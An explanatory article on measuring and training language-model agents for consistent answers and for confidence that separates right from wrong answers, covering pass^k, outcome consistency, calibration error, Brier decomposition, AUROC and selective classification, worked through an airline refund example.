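# Training AI models to answer consistently and to tell their right answers from their wrong ones

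## What are consistency and discrimination, and how do they differ from capability and calibration?

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text. People usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, but accuracy is an average and doesn't measure consistency or discrimination. Consistency is how reliably the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with higher confidence on the right ones. Both properties matter more in practice since companies began to run models as agents, systems that use tools to look up records, edit files or pay out money over many steps.

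In this field, capability often means accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration and discrimination both concern confidence and are easy to confuse, but a model can have either one without the other.

### An airline agent and a refund

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, illustrates consistency with an airline's customer-service agent. A customer asks for a refund on an order. Under identical conditions, the agent approves the request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. We will assume that the airline's policy entitles the customer to the refund.

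The agent gets this request right three times in five. Capability is that rate averaged over all the requests the agent handles. The airline might report 60%, or 90% if most other requests are easier, but this customer couldn't tell from either figure what to expect.

The agent is inconsistent whichever answer is correct. If the policy had ruled out the refund, the agent would have been right in two of its five attempts instead of three, but exactly as inconsistent. Inconsistency of this kind means that one customer gets a refund while another in the same circumstances does not, which Rabanser and colleagues regard as a source of reputational damage and possibly of legal liability.

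Calibration is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate. Suppose the agent ends each attempt by writing down the probability that its decision was correct. Writing 60% every time would match its success rate, while writing 95% would be overconfident. A fair test of calibration needs many answers at each level of confidence, so five attempts are too few.

An agent discriminates between its right and wrong decisions if it is less sure when it is wrong, which here means giving lower confidence on the two denials than on the three approvals. An agent that writes 60% on all five decisions is well calibrated but does not discriminate, so its confidence doesn't help the airline find the two denials it should review.

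Consistency concerns the result, whatever the wording. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the state in which the agent leaves the world: an agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Two attempts that both pay the refund therefore agree, even if the messages to the customer differ. The idea also extends to rephrased requests. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and a consistent agent treats them alike. (Rabanser and colleagues put this under a separate heading, robustness.)

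### One property without another

An agent that misreads the refund policy may deny the request on every attempt. It is perfectly consistent and never right.

Equally capable agents can also differ widely in consistency. Suppose two agents both get 60% of decisions right, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of requests and always fails on the rest, while the other succeeds 60% of the time on every request. Engineers can list the first agent's problem cases and repair them or send them to staff. They can't make such a list for the second agent, because a request it handles well on Monday may go badly on Tuesday.

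A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model can be calibrated this way by setting every confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

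The reverse case is an agent that reports 95% confidence in every correct decision and 90% in every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a cut-off at 93% would catch them all. Rabanser and colleagues observe that such an agent can still support selective automation because it gives its right decisions higher confidence than its wrong ones. In selective automation, the operator lets the most confident decisions through and sends the others to a person. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) constructs a similar pair of cases and concludes that calibration and discrimination are logically independent.

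Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model's answers have always been right when it said "95%" and wrong when it said "90%", an engineer who knows this can convert the numbers afterwards without changing the model. But if the model gives every answer the same number, no conversion can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

This independence breaks down at perfect accuracy. An agent that never errs is automatically consistent, can be calibrated by declaring certainty every time, and has no wrong answers for discrimination to separate out. Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers could then pursue accuracy alone, but reply that agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, where two systems of equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the study, estimates that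 an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the other properties stopped mattering. They offer no measurement for that range, which is their judgement, but the reasoning is sound enough, because the less often an agent fails, the less it matters how its failures are spread.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models' output varies from run to run partly because they sample it one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure selects one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each choice therefore affects all the later ones.

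Suppose the airline agent has written "Your refund request is" and the model gives "approved" a probability of 60% and "denied" 40%. Drawing at random in those proportions yields, on average, three approvals in five. (A real agent usually settles the matter over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and an early difference of a single word can send that reasoning elsewhere.)

Temperature is a setting that adjusts the token probabilities before the model samples from them. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Below 1, more likely tokens become even more likely, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the 60% for "approved" to about 69%. Above 1, the probabilities become more even, and a temperature of 2 lowers the same 60% to about 55%. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the agent approves every request of this kind.

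That would be consistent, and in this case right. But if the model had put 60% on "denied", it would have wrongly turned down every customer at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more consistent but doesn't add to its knowledge of the refund policy.

Not every operator can adjust the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, offer users no temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting if a user sends one, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Even at temperature zero, the arithmetic and the load on the servers cause some variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes another source of variation for agents, whose tools may return different results, or return them at different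 times, even when the agent and the task stay the same.

### Where a confidence comes from

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model reasons, gives its answer and then writes a probability that the answer is correct, usually called its stated or verbalised confidence. It generates this number token by token, conditioned on the question, the reasoning and the answer, so the number can vary just as the rest of the text can.

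*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence before and after it attempts a question. Asking beforehand lets the operator decide where to send a question before paying for an answer. But with the five identical refund requests, nothing distinguishes the ones that will end in approval from the ones that will end in denial until the attempts begin. Confidence given beforehand can therefore separate easy requests from hard ones, but it can't identify which attempts at a single request went wrong.

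Another method is to read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. These take no extra computation where the provider reveals them. But they measure how likely a particular wording was, so a correct answer with several natural phrasings has its probability split among them. After a long chain of reasoning, the model may also give the final word a probability near 1 even though the reasoning could easily have gone another way.

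The operator can instead run the question several times and compare the answers. If three of five answers are "approved", the confidence in "approved" is 60%. Yona and colleagues base their account of honest uncertainty on this idea. In their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They concede that this leaves out errors the model would repeat every time, which they call honest mistakes. For example, if an agent always misreads the refund policy in the same way, its answers would agree completely and its wrong answer would get 100% confidence. Measuring confidence this way puts consistency and discrimination in some tension, because the more consistently a model repeats its errors, the harder they are to detect by comparing its answers.

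*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between verbal confidence, behavioural confidence (based on agreement among answers) and internal signals. These can differ for the same answer, so a claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" depends on which one the researcher measured.

### How training changes the answers

A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then adapt it to follow instructions and solve problems. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it questions paired with good answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more likely.

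Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled attempts, called rollouts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines whether each rollout earns a reward, for example by comparing its answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

Developers still need a rule for turning rewards into changes to the weights. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each rollout against the others for the same question. Suppose the refund request is a training question, and a check gives 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. If three of five rollouts approve the refund, the average reward is 0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in the approvals more likely because their reward is above the average, and the tokens in the denials less likely because theirs is below it. When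 all five rollouts succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that supervised fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning both judge each output by itself. This is true even of GRPO, which compares rollouts only to decide how strongly to reinforce each one. The reward for a rollout still depends on whether that rollout is correct, and in plain RLVR it does not depend on how confident the model was. Pres and colleagues advocate a consistency objective, a training term that scores several outputs together, for example by penalising the model when its answers to two phrasings of one question conflict. Because such a term need not involve the right answer, they would keep an ordinary objective beside it to rule out trivial solutions, such as an agent that is consistent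 because it refuses every refund.

### Assisted and unattended use

An agent's behavior also depends on the scaffold, the software that calls the model, gives it tools and combines or checks its outputs. The airline's scaffold lets the model read the booking and issue the payment. It might also have the model make the decision five times and take the majority answer, or pass doubtful cases to an employee. Anthropic stresses that testing an agent always means testing the model and the scaffold together.

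If an employee reviews every decision before it takes effect, inconsistency is mostly a nuisance, because the employee can overrule a wrong denial. Without that review, the denial becomes the airline's decision. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of coding assistants, which are far from dependable, to this kind of human review. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that organisations that must answer to auditors have another reason to care about consistency, because compliance rules may require reproducible and explainable behaviour.

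Human review is limited because few organisations can check everything with equal care, and Yona and colleagues expect checking to become harder as outputs grow more sophisticated. Reviewers with limited time need to know which answers are most likely to be wrong, and this depends on the model's discrimination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on average and still give its correct and incorrect predictions the same confidence. An unattended agent also needs discrimination, because it should hand a case over or abstain when an error is likely.

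Rabanser and colleagues describe a real dispute in which such a safeguard was missing. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no hint of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to every customer or only to some. The difference matters to the airline because an error that is always the same can be corrected the same way each time.

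Some uses call for less consistency. Brainstorming tools and writing assistants work poorly if they return the same ideas or the same story every time, so a higher temperature can help. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that pressure towards consistency during training may conflict with the exploration that lets a model find new strategies.

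## How is consistency across repeated queries measured?

To measure consistency, a tester gives an agent the same task n times and counts the successes, c. The fraction c/n estimates p, the agent's true chance of success on that task. Averaging c/n over all tasks gives accuracy, also known as pass@1. Consistency measures combine the same counts in other ways.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents with a second language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct final state, checks the agent's messages for the required information, and scores the run 1 for success or 0 for failure. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn a 1 after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. The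 simulated customer also words things differently each time, so the conversation varies between runs of a task even though the request is the same.

### One success in k attempts, or k in a row

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of k candidates. A customer who asks for a refund has no such test for picking the right decision out of five. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed, which equals p^k. On a task the agent solves only some of the time, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0 as k grows.

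Putting c/n in place of p is the obvious way to estimate pass^k, but the result is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace this to the shape of the curve: because p^k bends upwards, a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Yao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator instead:

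pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimator is the share of all groups of k different runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Both need at least k runs of each task.

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^4. Six runs contain 15 possible groups of four, and 10 of them include the failed run. The other 5 contain only successes, so the estimate is 5/15, or one third, although the agent succeeded in 83% of its runs. If two of the six runs had failed, the estimate would be one fifteenth.

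An estimate for one task is also very rough. If p is 5/6, the true pass^4 is 0.48, but six runs will give an estimate of 1 about a third of the time, 1/3 about 40% of the time, and 1/15 or less otherwise. These estimates average 0.48, but their standard error (the typical size of the miss) is 0.38. The estimator becomes useful only when the tester averages it over many tasks.

Both estimators assume that n counts separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows how software can inflate the score by counting each unit test, a small automatic check on a program, as an attempt. One program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a perfect 1, even though each program is a single attempt that failed most of its tests.

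### Two agents with the same accuracy

If the two agents described earlier, both 60% accurate, repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks, agent A always solves the same six, while agent B solves each task with probability 0.6.

Repetition doesn't change A's results, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.60. B's pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five tries, is 1 − 0.4^5, or 0.99. Its pass^5, the chance that all five tries succeed, is 0.6^5, or 0.078.

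| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

B would rank far ahead of A if a tester reported only pass@5, and far behind if the tester reported only pass^5. The tester also has to compute pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising A's overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.078, which matches B's pass^5, but A's actual pass^5 is nearly eight times as high.

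A single pass^k figure depends on both accuracy and consistency. An agent that solved every task with probability 0.90 would also get A's pass^5 of 0.60, although it is much more accurate than A and less consistent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, tries to remove the effect of accuracy by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is 1 for A and 0.36 for B. But accuracy still affects it, since it rises to 0.81 for an agent that, like B, has the same chance of solving every task, but with a probability of 0.90.

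Rabanser and colleagues use the measure in the last row of the table. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success probability p is p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. They divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this score over tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Doubling the probability that two runs have the same outcome, p² + (1 − p)², and subtracting 1 gives the same task score.

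Mixed results score low on this scale. The airline agent that approved a refund in three of five attempts scores 0.04 on that request, and approving it in four of five would score only 0.36.

### Too few runs

Outcome consistency comes out too high when the tester runs each task only a few times. The tester has to use the observed success rate in place of p, and the chance variation in that rate gets squared along with everything else. With K runs, the expected score is

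(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but its score from five runs averages 0.2. In 2 of the 32 possible sequences of five outcomes, all the outcomes match, and the agent scores 1 by luck. Agent B's expected score with five runs is 0.23 instead of 0.04, while Agent A still scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, so 0.2 is in effect the bottom of their scale. Agents tested with the same number of runs stay in the right order on average, although the gaps between their scores shrink by a fifth. A score from five runs is not comparable with one from twenty. The corrected score is (K × measured average − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task.

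The formula has also changed. A copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page from March 2026 divides the variance by p(1 − p), where p is the observed success rate, instead of by 0.25. As written, that formula gives 0 to any task with mixed outcomes, so four successes in five runs score the same as three. The overall score is then the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome, which for B would average 0.088 with five runs. In the later version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an earlier preprint. Published scores may not be comparable if they were calculated with different formulas.

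Extra runs can't make up for too few tasks either. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an agent's average score into two parts. One comes from luck within each task and shrinks with more runs. The other comes from which tasks happened to be in the test and shrinks only with more tasks. If the ten tasks are a random sample from a much larger set and the tester runs each five times, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.07 for B but 0.15 for A, because A's score depends entirely on which tasks the tester drew. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 0.025, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

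### Runs that are not independent

The formula p^k holds only if the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes the case where k runs share a hidden condition. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds 90% of the time when the booking system is healthy and 30% of the time when it is slow, and each condition holds half the time, so its average success rate is 60%. If all five runs take place in the same hour and meet the same condition, the chance that all five succeed is 0.30, not the 0.078 that the formula gives. Shared conditions can only raise pass^k above the average success rate to the power k. Testing an agent in one sitting can therefore make it look more dependable than it would be over a month.

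In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten models three times on each of 396 tasks and reported systematic violations of the independence assumption. Testers have to look for such violations within a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks also raise the average pass^k even when every run is independent, as with agent A (0.60 against 0.078).

Khanal and colleagues also calculate pass^k separately for tasks of different lengths, from those a person could finish in five minutes to those that take over two hours. A single average would hide a sharp drop on the long tasks. Where pass^k is close to zero for every agent, they instead give partial credit by adding up the weights of the subtasks an agent completed, so an agent that finishes eight of ten steps scores higher than one that finishes a single step.

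### Steps and costs

Two runs of a task may reach the same result by different routes, which matters to anyone who has to audit them. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent the routes are by comparing every pair of runs, and call this trajectory consistency.

One version compares the types of action. The tester works out what proportion of each run's actions were of each type, giving two lists of proportions, P and Q, and finds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

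JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the types of action. The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The other version compares the order of actions using edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. In both versions, the score is 1 minus the average divergence or distance over pairs of runs.

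In one run, the airline agent might look up the booking, read the policy and pay the refund. If it reads the policy before looking up the booking in a second run, the two runs score 1 for type but only 0.33 for order. If it looks up the booking twice, skips the policy and pays the refund in a third run, that run scores 0.79 for type and 0.67 for order against the first. Skipping the policy lowers the order score less than harmlessly swapping two steps, because edit distance gives every action equal weight.

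Princeton's page takes the square root of the divergence, which would lower that 0.79 to 0.54, and compares only successful runs. The paper's table of formulas includes neither step.

Resource consistency measures whether repeated runs use similar amounts of resources such as money, time and tool calls. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. If the average of these ratios is v, the score is e^(−v). Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request, which would score about 0.40. An agent that used 50,000 tokens and 47 calls every time would score 1, because the score measures only variation.

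Rabanser and colleagues' overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, so it can look acceptable even when outcomes are close to random. An agent that scored 0.04 for outcomes, 0.9 for trajectories and 0.8 for resources would score 0.58 overall, so the outcome score is worth checking separately. They suggest leaving trajectories out when it is useful for an agent to try different routes.

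### Rephrased requests

To test consistency across rephrased requests, Rabanser and colleagues have GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They divide the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. This measures whether rewording lowers accuracy, not whether the agent gives the same answer to both wordings. Suppose an agent is given ten tasks and solves tasks 1 to 6 in the original wording and tasks 5 to 10 in the paraphrase. Its accuracy is 60% both times, so it scores 1, even though the rewording changed the outcome on eight tasks.

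Measuring agreement requires comparing the answers directly. For example, an agent might receive five wordings of one refund request, approve three and deny two. Of the ten pairs of wordings, three agree on approval and one on denial, so agreement is 0.4.

That figure needs a baseline, because some disagreement would occur without any rewording. Two runs of agent B on the same request have the same outcome only 52% of the time. If B's outcomes on two paraphrases also matched 52% of the time, the wording would have made no difference. A tester therefore has to repeat each wording several times and compare agreement between different wordings with agreement between repeats of the same wording. The paraphrases must also keep the original meaning, because one that accidentally changed the travel date would make a careful agent look inconsistent.

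### Agreement and repeated correctness

Outcome consistency measures whether a model repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails, while answer agreement measures whether it gives the same answer each time. Neither requires the answers to be right. If the correct answer to a question is 17 and a model gives five different wrong answers, its outcomes are consistent because every attempt fails, but its answers don't agree. If it answers 15 all five times, it is consistent on both measures, though every answer is wrong.

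| Five answers | Pairs that agree | Outcome consistency | Estimated pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12, 15, 19, 20, 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 17, 17, 17, 12, 12 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores perfectly on agreement and outcome consistency, and only pass^5 reveals the failure. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time also has perfect outcome consistency, because it always fails. Agreement is the only one of the three measures that a tester can compute without knowing the correct answer, which makes it attractive for live systems. A tester who knows the correct answers should report accuracy alongside agreement and outcome consistency.

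### Faulty answer keys

Accuracy, outcome consistency and pass^k all depend on the answer key being right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, including one that described ten stalls of cows and then referred to "the twenty stalls".

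On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures came from such errors. The rest included real failures that people had tended to dismiss as noise in the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues note that their count is a minimum, because their method misses any bad question on which every model matched the key.

These errors matter more for pass^k than for most uses of a benchmark, because pass^k is meant to identify agents that almost never fail. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, an agent that answers every question correctly can't score above 0.95, and the tester can't tell it apart from an agent that really fails on 5% of questions.

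A wrong answer key can lower pass^5 without changing outcome consistency. Suppose the key for a refund request is "deny" when the correct answer under the policy is "approve". An agent that approves 90% of the time is then scored as succeeding 10% of the time. Its pass^5 on that task falls from 0.59 to 0.00001, but its outcome consistency stays at 0.64, because (2p − 1)² is the same for p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Where many answers are possible, a wrong key can raise outcome consistency, because an agent that alternates between the right answer and a wrong one may be marked wrong every time. An ambiguous question can lower outcome consistency if the agent alternates between two defensible answers and only one is marked correct.

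Repeated runs can help find bad tasks. Yao and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks more than 40 times and checked every task with a low or zero success rate. However, Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) that found faults in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in every case on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50, but consistency was not reliably higher.

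## How is discrimination between correct and incorrect answers measured?

To measure discrimination, a tester needs two numbers for each answer: the model's confidence, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual measures all use these numbers, but they can rank two models differently.

Suppose two models like those described earlier each answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. The flat model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The overconfident model gives 0.95 to its six right answers and 0.90 to its four wrong ones.

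### Pairs of right and wrong answers

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The tester pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculates

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives 24 pairs. The overconfident model has higher confidence in the correct answer in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. The flat model has equal confidence in both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Random confidences would also score 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

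The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers that pass each possible confidence cut-off. The area under it equals the score from counting pairs. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so being 90% sure of its mistakes does not in itself lower the overconfident model's score.

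### Calibration error and the Brier score

For expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Princeton's *Methodology* page calculates expected calibration error (ECE) using ten bins of equal width. The flat model's answers all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. The overconfident model's answers all fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.93 and accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.33.

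The choice of bins affects the result. If the software put a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin below, the overconfident model's ECE would be 0.39. ECE also comes out too high in small samples. A flat model with a true success rate of 60% would have an average ECE of 0.12 on ten answers, because it would often get five or seven right instead of six.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all answers. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The flat model scores 0.24. The overconfident model scores 0.326, almost all of it from the four wrong answers, which contribute 0.81 each before averaging.

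Rabanser and colleagues describe the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best by reporting its true belief. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. (Some researchers use the Brier score as a training reward for this reason.)

The flat model has the better Brier score and ECE, but its confidence scores are no help in finding its errors. A cut-off at 0.92 would remove all of the overconfident model's errors and keep all its correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which would give the flat model 0.76 and the overconfident model 0.67. They also report calibration and AUROC separately, and AUROC is more useful for someone deciding which answers to check.

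### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who was interested in judging weather forecasts, showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose a model uses only a few distinct confidence values. It gives the value P to n of its N answers and gets a share s of those right, and its overall accuracy is a. Then, summing over the confidence values,

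Brier score = Σ (n/N)(s − P)² − Σ (n/N)(s − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, which Murphy called reliability. The second, resolution, measures how far the accuracy at each confidence value is from the overall accuracy. A model with high resolution is right much more often at some confidence values than at others, which lowers its Brier score. The third term depends only on overall accuracy and is the Brier score a model would get by always giving that accuracy as its confidence.

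Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same numbers. The method replaces each confidence with the actual success rate at that confidence, then recalculates the Brier score. The improvement is the calibration error. Resolution is how much better the corrected confidences score than a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. For the overconfident model, the correction turns 0.95 into 1 and 0.90 into 0, so the corrected Brier score is 0.

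| | Flat model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.326 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0.326 |
| – resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.24 |
| – base-rate term | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model has the highest resolution possible at 60% accuracy, and its whole Brier score comes from poor calibration.

Resolution is the part closest to discrimination. High resolution shows that the confidences carry information about correctness, but unlike AUROC, it doesn't show whether higher confidence means a better chance of being right. If the overconfident model gave 0.90 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.24, but its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

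Testers often have to put confidences into bins to calculate these terms, and Siegert explains that the binned terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. With both of the overconfident model's values in one bin, its resolution drops to 0 and the terms add up to 0.349 instead of 0.326. Bins that are too narrow overstate resolution. If every answer had its own confidence value, each success rate would be 0 or 1, and even random confidences would appear to have perfect resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that splitting the score on a sample overstates how well corrected forecasts could do.

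### Answering only the most confident questions

An operator who automates only some decisions needs to know how accurate those decisions will be. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) sets out the theory for a classifier that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk is its average error on those cases. Lowering coverage should lower risk if the classifier declines the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

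Plotting accuracy against coverage shows this trade-off. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The overconfident model's accuracy is 100% up to 60% coverage, then falls to 86% at 70% coverage and to 60% when it answers everything. The flat model can't rank its answers, so picking among them at random gives an average accuracy of 60% at any coverage.

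The overconfident model's ranking is the best possible. For a model with overall accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the difference between this and the model's actual accuracy the selective classification gap. At 60% coverage, the gap is 0 for the overconfident model and 0.4 for the flat one.

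AUROC reduces the ranking to one number, which can hide differences that matter to an operator. Suppose model X gives its highest confidence to a wrong answer, followed by six right answers and then three wrong ones. Model Y ranks four right answers first, then three wrong, two right and one wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. An operator who automates the 40% of decisions with the highest confidence gets 75% accuracy from X and 100% from Y. An operator who automates 70% gets 86% from X and 57% from Y.

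The area under the accuracy-coverage curve can measure how well a model distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, but Rabanser and Papernot note that it favours models that are already accurate when they answer everything. The measure on Princeton's page avoids some of this bias. It divides the model's shortfall from the ideal curve by that of a random ranking and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. For an operator who already knows what share of decisions to automate, the accuracy at that coverage is more useful than either summary.

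A perfect ranking may be impossible. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised setting without noise, in which one of the rules the learner considers is always right. The learner can then avoid all errors by accepting a case only if every rule that fits the training examples agrees on the answer. The share of rejected cases shrinks as the training data grow if the number of rules is finite, but if it is infinite, the learner may have to reject every case, even when each rule simply draws a straight line between two classes.

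Rabanser and Papernot look at what limits a classifier in practice. They show that the gap can't exceed the sum of five terms:

- noise, where the input doesn't determine the right answer
- the model's inability to learn the best decision rule
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases
- chance variation from a finite test set
- imperfect training and differences between test conditions and real use

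Only the third is directly about confidence. Agent B from the previous section has a 60% chance of success on every task. If it had to give its confidence before each attempt, its gap at 60% coverage would be 0.4, and better confidence estimates couldn't reduce it.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to test whether a model's confidence could be better, by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence didn't reflect some useful information.

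### Rescaling confidence

The calibration repair mentioned earlier applies a function to the confidences. If that function is strictly increasing, the answers keep the same order, including any ties, so AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve don't change.

For the overconfident model, the function 20c − 18 turns 0.95 into 1 and 0.90 into 0. This lowers its ECE and Brier score to 0 and leaves its AUROC at 1. A careful engineer would fit the function on separate answers and avoid confidences of exactly 0 or 1, since ten answers are too few to justify certainty. No function can help the flat model discriminate. Weather forecasters face the same limit, and Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always improve a forecast's reliability but not its resolution.

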